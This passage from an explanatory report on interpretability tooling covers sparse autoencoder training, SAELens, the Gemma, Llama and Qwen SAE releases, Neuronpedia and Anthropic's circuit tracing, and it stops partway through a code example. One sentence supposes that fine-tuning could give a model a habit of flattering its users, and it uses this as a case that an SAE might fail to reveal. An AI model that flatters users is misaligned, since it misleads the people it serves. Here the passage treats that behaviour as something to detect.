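Skipping the shuffle seems to matter less than researchers had assumed. Lindsey and colleagues found that it barely affected the final quality of their transcoders, although training became less stable. They suggest that large batches may partly replace shuffling. Even without shuffling, a batch of 65,536 tokens, the size in one of their speed tests, would contain 64 different passages of 1,024 tokens. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled only within groups of about a million activations and guessed that a perfect shuffle would add little, but they didn't test this systematically. Neither group reports how many extra tokens an unshuffled run might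 need to reach the same quality, and extra tokens take more computing time.

Computing activations on demand also means running the language model again to train a second SAE with a different sparsity setting. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They recommend computing activations on demand if disk space is short or if researchers already know exactly which settings they want.

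Compression offers a compromise. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present a library for cross-layer transcoders that can store each activation as an 8-bit number and then compress the files. They report that this reduced a cache of 300 million tokens from Llama 3.2 1B from about 20 TB to around 4 TB. The starting figure is about half the 39 TB implied by the calculation above, so the two groups may have counted different things. Rounding to 8 bits also introduced a 12.5 percent reconstruction error before the transcoder was trained.

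In the largest open models, the activations from even one layer take up a lot of storage. Goodfire stored activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which took about 33 TB after compression. Each eight-GPU server processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten servers finished in six hours, and one would have needed two and a half days. A university group could perhaps rent enough hardware for one such experiment, but it would struggle to repeat it for every layer.

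### Training an SAE with SAELens

Joseph Bloom, who also co-created Neuronpedia, created SAELens and released it with three co-developers, including David Chanin of University College London. Chanin belongs to Decode Research, which publishes the library's documentation. The library's 2024 project page, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, lists its aims as training SAEs, analysing them and producing insights that make AI safer.

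To train an SAE, a researcher fills in a configuration and passes it to a training runner. An example from Decode Research trains an SAE on a one-layer model that writes children's stories. The TransformerLens-style hook name `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` selects the output of the model's MLP, a vector of 1,024 numbers. Other settings specify the text to run through the model and set the number of features to 16,384 and the sparsity weight λ to 5. λ rises gradually at the start of training, and the learning rate falls towards the end.

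A component called the activation store supplies the training data. In this example, it streams text from the internet, runs the model on passages of 256 tokens and keeps the resulting activations in a buffer. The researcher doesn't have to save the activations to disk, and can change the buffer's size in the configuration.

### A common format for finished SAEs

People who never train an SAE can also use SAELens to load finished ones. A finished SAE consists of a short settings file and a file of weights, and a public registry in the SAELens code lists the collections that the library can find by name. To load one of Google's SAEs, a researcher calls `SAE.from_pretrained` with two names, such as `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post` for the collection and `layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium` for the SAE within it. These names specify the model (the chat version of Gemma 3 4B), the place (the residual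 stream after layer 17), the number of features and the sparsity level. The example on Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page requests layer 12, but the technical paper lists only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for this collection, so users who copy the example may get an error.

People who train SAEs with other software can also use the SAELens format. The *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* on Hugging Face, for example, were trained with their creator's own code but packaged for SAELens.

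The registry saves the most work when an experiment compares several models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) loaded SAEs for two Gemma models and a Llama model by name, even though two organisations had trained them. The version of SAELens it used couldn't load transcoders, so it had to select those files by hand for each layer. The transcoders selected for the first 11 layers averaged between 70 and 115 active features per token, a difference that could affect comparisons between layers.

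### Testing SAEs against known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extended SAELens with artificial data whose true features are known. Their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. To produce a training vector, the program chooses which features are active, multiplies each one's direction by a strength, and adds up the scaled directions.

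The benchmark's data is meant to resemble a real model's activations. A few features are common and most are rare. Some tend to appear together, and others form hierarchies. For example, a "golden retriever" feature can be active only when the "dog" feature is active and the "poodle" feature is not. The benchmark has 128 such hierarchies, which cover 10,880 of the features. On average, 34 features are active in each vector.

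Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million vectors each, which took 15 to 20 minutes per SAE on one H100 GPU. They matched every learned feature to the closest true one and measured how well it detected that true feature. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and combines how often the true feature is present when the learned one activates with how often the learned one activates when the true feature is present.

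The best type, the Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88. It has to reconstruct the activation several times, using progressively larger parts of its dictionary, which encourages it to learn general concepts first. It detected features best despite reconstructing the vectors poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs pick features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. This gave the most accurate reconstructions but poor feature detection. Reconstruction error is one of the figures developers most often report for their SAEs, but here it was a poor indicator of whether the features were right.

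Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a separate simple classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these classifiers averaged 0.974. This shows that the information needed to identify the features was present, although the comparison favours the classifiers because they were trained with the correct answers, while the SAEs had to find the features without them.

The SAEs fell short on this benchmark even though each concept in it corresponds to a single direction by design. Some researchers suggest that SAEs fail on language models because concepts may not correspond to single directions, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and how people train them. One objection is that their SAEs had room for only a quarter of the features, which rewards an SAE for blending several features into one. They reply that SAEs for real models are also too small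 and that a good method should work despite that. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly the features are correlated, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesses.

The ranking of SAE types is less certain than the general result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a separate run on the same benchmark with different training settings. TopK recovered the feature directions best, with an average similarity of 0.825 with 100 active features, while the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.375. The study used a different measure of recovery, and 100 is well above the true average of 34 active features. But TopK also scored far higher than Matryoshka with 20 active features (0.644 compared with 0.309). Training settings may therefore matter as much as the choice of SAE.

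Researchers now also use the benchmark to test other benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a test set that consists of 35 SAEs trained on this data, three deliberately damaged SAEs, and one perfect SAE built from the true features. A benchmark that can't distinguish the perfect SAE from the damaged ones is of little use on a real model.

### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024 because, as Lieberum and colleagues explain, the cost of training a full set of SAEs was limiting research outside industry. Many earlier SAEs for modern models covered only the residual stream at a single layer, and some were for private models. Gemma Scope has separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and it also covers a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400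 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features are probably duplicates. Most of these SAEs come in several sparsity levels, and counting each version separately brings the total to over 2,000 SAEs.

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20 percent as much computation as training GPT-3 took, and saved about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations, about 170 times the 131 TB in the Llama example. The activations from one place in one layer of the 9B model took up about 110 TB, because the team saved them for 8 billion tokens at 32 bits per number.

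Reading the data back fast enough was difficult. With eight of Google's TPU chips, a training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features. A batch of that size from the 9B model is about 59 MB, so the disks had to supply 1.3 GB per second to keep up with a single training run. The team therefore used shared data servers. Each read its part of the data from disk once and passed the batches to several training runs, which might differ only in their sparsity setting. Runs that fell behind could receive the data in a different order, but the team thought the gain in efficiency was worth it.

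To test an SAE, Lieberum and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Errors in the residual stream worsened predictions more than errors in the attention or MLP outputs. They think this is because later layers depend on the residual stream for everything earlier layers computed, while a single attention or MLP output is a small part of the total.

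### Gemma Scope 2

The second release, in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, list what they trained for each layer:

- 12 SAEs, for three places in the layer, two dictionary sizes and two sparsity levels
- 8 transcoders, in the same sizes and sparsity levels, with and without a direct connection that handles the simple linear part of the MLP's work

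Across the five models' 188 layers, this makes 2,256 SAEs and 1,504 transcoders for the base models, and the same numbers for the chat models. Four layers in each model have a wider selection, including residual-stream SAEs with a million features. The release also has dictionaries that span several layers, including cross-layer transcoders, which take so much compute to train that the team made them only for the two smallest models.

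McDougall and colleagues report that the engineering was harder than for the first release. If they had again stored activations for 8 billion tokens at 32 bits per number, the SAEs for the base models alone would have required about 60 petabytes of storage, three times as much as the equivalent part of Gemma Scope.

Gemma Scope saved effort by reusing dictionaries that were already trained. For the chat models, it trained the base model's SAEs further on conversations, using prompts from two public collections and answers from Gemma itself. It built the multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, after removing features that repeated a concept from an earlier layer.

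Google DeepMind kept its large-scale data system in-house but shared some of the methods. It provides Mishax, the tool it used to access Gemma 3's activations, and a notebook tutorial on training JumpReLU SAEs. A reader can learn the technique from these, but working at Google DeepMind's scale also requires petabytes of storage and the servers to read them.

McDougall and colleagues hoped that outsiders would use the release to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour, and were less excited about research into new types of SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso presumably see more value in that research, since they found that none of the existing types worked well enough. Both groups accept that there is no settled way to measure an SAE's quality on a real model.

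### Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope

Other groups have released similar collections. *Llama Scope* (2024), from the research group OpenMOSS, presents 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B. OpenMOSS also published its training code and still maintains a training library that, like SAELens, can use TransformerLens to collect activations.

In 2026, the Qwen team at Alibaba released 544 SAEs for seven of its open-weight models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains that they cover the residual stream at every layer, with two versions for each layer. The team wanted to show that features could help developers improve a model as well as study it. In one example, a Qwen3 model answering an English prompt slipped into Chinese. The team ranked the features active in the faulty answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered entirely in English.

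| Release | Models | Places covered | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders for 2B | Google's own |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders | SlimPajama, a public dataset |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, all five sizes | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders; multi-layer dictionaries | Google's own, plus public prompts for chat models |
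| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | Alibaba's own |

### What a downloaded dictionary can and cannot do

With a downloaded SAE, a researcher can see which features are active on any text, add or remove them while the model runs, and follow them from layer to layer. Google's licence allows people to modify and redistribute its SAEs. People who don't want to run anything can start in the browser, where Neuronpedia's *Examining Safety-Relevant Features and Circuits in Gemma 3* gives a guided tour of features in the 27B chat model.

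Downloaded SAEs need no further training, but running them can still take a lot of memory. A million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B has about 7.5 billion weights, nearly as many as the model itself. The researcher needs enough memory for both, or has to process the activations in two stages. Google recommends its SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 features and medium sparsity for most purposes.

The lab's choices are harder to change. An SAE works for one place in one model, so the Gemma 2 collection doesn't work for Gemma 3. An SAE's features also depend on its training text. If a subject was rare in that text, the SAE may have no feature for it, and users can't search Google's or Alibaba's private data to check. Outsiders also can't repeat the training with one change, such as leaving out all the medical text. They would have to train a new SAE from scratch on public text.

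*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3. These fill a gap in the official release, Qwen-Scope, which mostly covers base models. The training data, FineWeb-Edu, is public, which makes the training easier to reproduce.

Fine-tuned models are an intermediate case. Fine-tuning changes the activations, but often not by much, and McDougall and colleagues cite earlier results in which SAEs transferred well from base models to chat models. Researchers can therefore apply the downloaded SAE to the fine-tuned model and check how much the reconstruction error has risen. If it has risen too far, they can train the SAE further on activations from the fine-tuned model, as Google DeepMind did for its chat models. This probably requires far fewer activations than training a new SAE.

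The reconstruction error can still look acceptable when the SAE has missed exactly what the researcher wanted to find. For example, fine-tuning might give a model a new habit of flattering its users in a particular way. An SAE trained on the original model could omit the habit from its reconstruction or spread it over several unrelated features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study what fine-tuning does inside a model, and any such study has to allow for the possibility that the most important change has no feature of its own.

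## Neuronpedia: a public browser for features

Neuronpedia is a free website that hosts dashboards for tens of millions of features in open models. Each dashboard helps a researcher see what a feature responds to, which they can't learn just by downloading the trained SAE. OpenAI and Anthropic had already built similar browsers for their own research.

### What the labs' browsers offered

In May 2023 OpenAI published a neuron viewer and GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits team members with the viewer, a pipeline for collecting each neuron's strongest activations, and several other interfaces.

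Most of the explanations were poor. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, whose explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The explanations also covered only what activated a neuron, not its effect on the model's output. A neuron that activates on full stops might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences, and its explanation would be the same either way. But OpenAI released the data, the viewer and the code, and GPT-2 was already available to download, so anyone could check the results.

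Anthropic's browser covered a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer. The largest had about 34 million features. Readers of the online paper could click on a feature to see texts that activated it, or explore a map of related features. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

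Outsiders couldn't repeat this experiment because they had no access to Claude's activations. Anthropic's staff had a server for the SAEs, a page that displayed the features active on any prompt, and a steering interface for changing them. The public examples came from two research datasets that included none of the conversations used to fine-tune Claude, so Templeton and colleagues warn that the examples may not clearly show features concerned with chat. Anthropic also withheld the model's size and simplified how the text was divided into tokens.

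Both browsers are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries don't fit any later Claude.

### How to make a feature dashboard

Neuronpedia's dashboards follow the design of Anthropic's, which Callum McDougall reproduced in a public tool called SAE Vis. Making them takes up to five steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and the SAE.
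2. For each feature, keep the passages with the strongest activations, and record the share of tokens on which the feature is active (its density).
3. Calculate which output tokens the feature makes more or less likely.
4. Give some of this evidence to a language model, which writes a label.
5. Score the label by testing how well it predicts the feature's activations.

The third step usually needs no text at all. If d is the feature's direction in the residual stream and uᵥ is the vector the model uses to score token v, the feature's direct effect on that token is

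effect(v) = uᵥ · d

A feature's dashboard lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The calculation behind these results skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it is less informative for features in early layers.

The amount of text in the first step determines which features get useful examples. Many of Neuronpedia's older dashboards used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.1 million tokens. A feature that activates once in a million tokens would have about three examples. Neuronpedia's newer dashboards for Gemma 3 27B used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, which would give the same feature about 120 examples. These newer passages came from public collections of chatbot conversations, the kind of text missing from Anthropic's examples.

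Even with plenty of text, the strongest examples can make a feature look more specific than it is. Almost all the highest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were on references to the bridge, but weaker ones included references to other bridges and tourist attractions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labels scored significantly better when the study drew examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the top.

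### Reading a real page

Neuronpedia has a page for feature 22529 in an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The feature is active on 0.409 percent of tokens. GPT-3.5 labelled it "release details such as dates and locations", and GPT-4o mini gave it a similar label. Anyone who read only the labels would think the feature was about product launches.

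The output tokens suggest a different explanation. The ten the feature promotes most are "lieu", "conjunction", "accordance", "clusively", "clusions", "regards", "order", "addition", "hopes" and "clus". All of them can follow "in", as in "in lieu of", "in accordance with" or "inclusions". The feature therefore probably marks the word "in", which is common in announcements that something came out in Japan in March. Both labelling models seem to have described the subject of the passages instead of the word "in".

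A researcher who trusted the label might switch the feature off to stop GPT-2 discussing release dates, but would instead interfere with how the model handles the preposition "in". The researcher could quickly check the label by entering a sentence that contains "in" but has nothing to do with releases. Neuronpedia runs models and SAEs on its servers so that people can do this, because the strongest examples can be misleading, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*.

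Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, later changed the labelling method to deal with mistakes like this. The original method, adapted from OpenAI's, showed the labelling model only the activating text (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). The new one also shows it the output tokens the feature promotes and the tokens immediately after the feature's strongest activations. For one Gemma 2 feature, the next token in every example was "8", and the label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8".

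Another Gemma 2 feature's label changed from "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code" to "cities". The new label fits the tokens that the feature promotes most, which include Nairobi, London, Dublin and Sydney, according to its Neuronpedia page. But the feature is active on 3.2 percent of tokens, and city names are surely much rarer than that in ordinary text. "Cities" therefore describes what the feature promotes better than when it activates, and the old label may have captured some of the other activations. Lin acknowledges that the new method could miss subtle patterns in longer passages, although he had not found a case.

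When a page has several labels, a disagreement between them is a useful warning. For example, Neuronpedia labels one Gemma 2 feature both "phrases describing a physical reaction to horror" and "in". People can also add their own labels. GPT-4 Turbo had linked one GPT-2 feature to "here" in stories and explanations, and a user specified the phrases "so here", "but here", "well here" and "and here".

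Researchers who look up many features at once can't examine each page this closely. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a search for Gemma 3 features that carry information about summary quality. Of the 140 features selected, 113 had a label on Neuronpedia. Only a few of these labels directly concerned summary evaluation, and many were about numbers or code. The labels may have been wrong, or the features may have tracked quality through something unexpected. *SAGE* (2025) presents an AI agent that proposes several explanations and tests each one on new text. This would help settle such cases but takes more computation than writing a label once.

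### What a label's score means

OpenAI's original scoring method, which Transformer Debugger also uses, is called simulation. A language model predicts activations from the label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. A prediction of 0, 0, 10, 0 scores a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. A prediction of 0, 10, 0, 0 puts the activation on the wrong token and scores −0.33.

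Fuzzing is a simpler method in which the model reads the label and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The score is the average of the model's accuracy on passages where the feature is active and its accuracy on passages where it isn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

Fuzzing scores can be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 sets of fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. The language models averaged 0.838, while a rule that ignored the label and the text and only counted marks scored 0.969.

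The rule worked because the software marked the two kinds of passage differently. In active passages, it marked only tokens with at least 30 percent of the passage's highest activation, an average of 1.9 per passage. In inactive passages, it marked random tokens, matching the number of tokens with any activation in an active passage, an average of 3.6. The rule required the number of marks on inactive passages, but a version without it still scored 0.902 on 500 other features, above the language models' 0.844.

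The language models may not have used this clue. When Chen marked both kinds of passage the same way and repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B, the model's score hardly changed. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. A better way to check a label is to compare its score with the score of an unrelated feature's label. On 49 features, with passages chosen to remove clues about where the feature was active, a commercial model's simulations had an average correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. Neuronpedia's labels therefore contain information about what activates these features, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves much unexplained.

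Most visitors don't see any score. Chen found only one SAE on the site with fuzzing results for many features. Among the first 1,200 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, just 12 had any.

### From a game to a research service

Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. He used data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team, as well as data from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection of neuron examples. William Saunders, who helped create OpenAI's neuron viewer, advised him informally.

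Neuronpedia began as a game in which players tried to explain a neuron from the texts that activated it, and a language model scored their answers. Lin hoped to use the best answers to train models that could explain neurons accurately. The game grew to include pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, as Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The comparison depends on an automatic score, but it fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did.

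Lin came to think that the game helped with only one part of one research question. Bloom published SAEs for GPT-2 small, and Lin, without being asked, generated dashboards for more than 3,000 features in each of the model's 12 layers. In early 2024, Neuronpedia dropped the game and focused on researchers, with Bloom setting the direction.

*Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that, even for a model as small as GPT-2, every group with a new SAE had to produce and store its own dashboards, label the features and find a way to share the results. Neuronpedia could do this once for everyone. Users could enter a sentence and search about 300,000 GPT-2 features for the ones it activated most, then send colleagues a link to any feature or list of features. In March 2024 the site added an API, so researchers' programs could request the same information. It also began to offer steering, which lets a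 visitor strengthen or suppress a feature and read what the model writes. Anthropic's staff had a similar tool for Claude, but outsiders couldn't use it to steer features they chose.

On March 31, 2025, Neuronpedia released its code and data. The data covered 11 models and totaled more than 4 TB, including over 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Lin had paused most other work for two months to prepare the code.

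### The site in late 2026

By October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed 40 models, counting base and chat versions separately, and more than 5 TB of data. The models range from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all have public weights. The site shows SAEs from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire, EleutherAI and individual researchers in the same format. Anyone can download the dashboards and labels.

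Coverage varies a lot between models. Neuronpedia had every Gemma 3 feature needed for the study of summary quality, but it had SAE features for only one layer of the Qwen 3.5 model also tested in that study. Some older collections have dashboards but no live testing on users' own text. Users have to ask the team to enable it on the page for Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, an OpenAI release from 2023.

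Neuronpedia has also expanded beyond SAE features. It can generate attribution graphs and translate activations into text, using methods that Anthropic developed. In June 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. The following month it added an interface for Anthropic's Jacobian Lens, a method for finding concepts that a model uses in its reasoning without writing them down.

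Neuronpedia may have to do extra work to support a new kind of model, as it did in a project with OpenAI. OpenAI had trained a small weight-sparse transformer that handles only Python code. Most of its weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections and people can trace them more easily. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the visualiser that Neuronpedia built for the model's MLPs. It displays a neuron in the middle, with lines for the parts of the residual stream the neuron reads from and writes to.

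The usual dashboard process failed at several points:

- Ordinary Python files contain comments and names that the model never saw in training, which produced meaningless examples. Neuronpedia had to simplify the code first.
- Negative activations also carry meaning in this model, so the dashboards show both ends of the scale. One neuron's strongest positive activations are on the keyword `for`, and its strongest negative ones are on the function `sorted`.
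- The existing labelling methods gave descriptions such as "snippets of code". A method written for Python produced more specific ones, such as "for loop and its iterable".

Lin and colleagues caution that the work is not fully validated and advise care in using it for research.

They launched the Interpretability Explorer at the same time, as a public beta. It is a map of tools, papers and replications, grouped by topic, and anyone can contribute to it. AI models had let people build an interpretability tool with a few dollars and a good prompt, so there were many more tools, and researchers kept asking which ones existed.

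### A small team, grants and the labs

Neuronpedia began as one person's project. Its first funding was a $2,500 grant in July 2023, according to *Regranting in 2026*. Bloom received $25,000 at the same time, enough for six months of independent research. When Lin and Bloom turned the site towards researchers in 2024, Lin was doing all the engineering and design full-time, on a one-year grant from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund.

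More people have contributed since then, but the team's time has remained a constraint. Lin wrote in March 2025 that collaborations "don't scale well" because they depended on Neuronpedia's own engineers. That June he apologised for a backlog of outside code contributions waiting for review. Work on a new method can delay all other work, and a researcher whose SAE needs an unusual dashboard may have to wait or write the code themselves.

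The site still depends on donors. Its home page names Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters. Anthropic is also one of its main collaborators and chose Neuronpedia to host the public interface for its attribution graphs (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Such partnerships give outsiders a working version of a lab's method, which the Claude 3 Sonnet browser did not. But they also give the labs some influence over how a small team spends its time, and the labs still decide which methods and models to share.

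Running models for the public costs money, so Neuronpedia limits how much each user can request through the API. In June 2025 its users made a record 100,000 requests in one day, a little over one per second. Researchers can ask for a higher limit for free. When the site added Llama 3.3 70B that November, it allowed at most four prompts of 256 tokens per request (*Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*), so analysing a million tokens would have taken at least 977 requests. That limit is workable for testing an idea, but a large study would be easier to run on the researcher's own hardware. Lin says that the faster engine Neuronpedia introduced in August 2026 lets the site raise its limits and host larger models.

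### Running a private copy

Since the 2025 release, anyone can set up their own copy of Neuronpedia. Researchers can load an SAE they have trained and get the dashboards, search, steering and API without waiting for Lin's team. The usage limits then depend on their hardware. They can also keep their copy private, so a company could use it to study a model it doesn't want to reveal.

The parts of Neuronpedia run as separate services, so a group can keep the web pages and replace the server that runs the model. The new server only has to accept the same requests and return answers in the same format. A group that already has a fast system for its own model could therefore connect it to Neuronpedia's interface. People can also import selected public datasets into their copy of Neuronpedia, or export their own datasets for others to use.

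Users who host Neuronpedia themselves take on the running costs. Browsing finished dashboards needs little more than a database, but testing new text or steering needs a machine that can run the model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the weights alone take about 140 GB at 16 bits. Someone with a new SAE also has to run millions of tokens through the model to make the dashboards, and pay for a language model to write the labels. At the time of the release, Lin thought the biggest risk was that the code was not documented or organised well enough for other people to use.

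If Neuronpedia loses its funding, another group could also use the public code and data to restore the existing pages. That group would need engineers and GPUs to keep live testing available and add new models.

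## Circuit tracing: a lab method rebuilt in the open

A feature's dashboard helps a researcher work out what the feature responds to, but it doesn't show which other features activated it or what it influenced in turn. On March 27, 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing those connections for a single prompt as an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Two months later, people outside Anthropic could use a public version on small open models.

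One of the Haiku examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The answer is the same either way, so a researcher has to look at the intermediate steps to tell which happened.

### Replacing the MLPs

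Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are awkward for tracing circuits. An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, but between two such places the MLPs mix the features through thousands of neurons, and a neuron's output isn't proportional to its input. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the whole layer's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace circuits in 2024, and Anthropic's later graphs follow essentially the same logic.

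The simplest version is a per-layer transcoder, which imitates one MLP. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. The training loss is like an SAE's, but summed over all layers.

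A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one feature, instead of one per layer, to represent a concept that persists through many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapses them into features in layer 1.

Anthropic's CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, and its largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the research model's MLPs with that CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They had left out easy prompts, but the replacement is still too inaccurate for studying a particular answer.

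The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, although it may compute it differently.

### From features to a graph

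With those parts frozen, the total input to a feature is a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error nodes. A source s contributes to a target t by

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is how much the target's input changes for each unit of it. The weight w covers every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. One backward pass gives all the contributions to one target, so the cost grows with the number of active features.

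Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To find the important ones, the software takes the absolute value of each connection and scales the values going into each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the values along each path to the output and adds up the products.

Suppose "Austin" gets 60 percent of its input from Texas features, 30 percent from capital features and 10 percent from error nodes. The Texas features get 80 percent of their input from the token "Dallas" and 20 percent from errors, while the capital features get all of their input from the token "capital". "Dallas" then has an influence of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, "capital" has 0.30, and errors account for the remaining 0.22. The graph's replacement score is the share of influence that leads back to the prompt instead of to errors, which here is 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78.

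Pruning typically leaves about 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the connections. The researcher then reads the dashboards of the remaining features and groups those with the same role into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods could produce all the groupings they needed.

### Changing Austin to Sacramento

In Haiku's graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model say a capital. The Texas features and the say-a-capital features both promote "Austin". Dallas features also promote "Austin" by a path that skips Texas, so the model seems to combine reasoning with memorised association.

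The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

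The public can run the same kind of test on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Code that Anthropic released in May 2025 made this possible, and that August Neuronpedia added steering to its graphs, so people could do it in a browser. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports three results:

| Change to the Dallas prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "capital" step | Texas |
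| Suppress the "Texas" step | Albany, the capital of New York |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

Lin calls the first two results "pretty strong evidence" for the two-step explanation, but not proof. Researchers can choose how strongly to push a feature, and a strong enough push might change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that route. The first two tests are more informative on this point because removing either step left the other working.

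### The public release

In March 2025 Anthropic published the code for its graph interface, advice on training CLTs and estimates of the cost. Its training system remained private, as Draye and colleagues point out. On May 29 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free Python library for making the graphs. Anthropic says Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in its Fellows programme, wrote the library with guidance from two of the original researchers. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia.

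The first release covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It used per-layer transcoders, which for Gemma came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, so the developers could offer circuit tracing before anyone had published a cross-layer transcoder for these models.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain that researchers previously had to combine several libraries to find, display and test a circuit. Now two lines produce a graph:

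```
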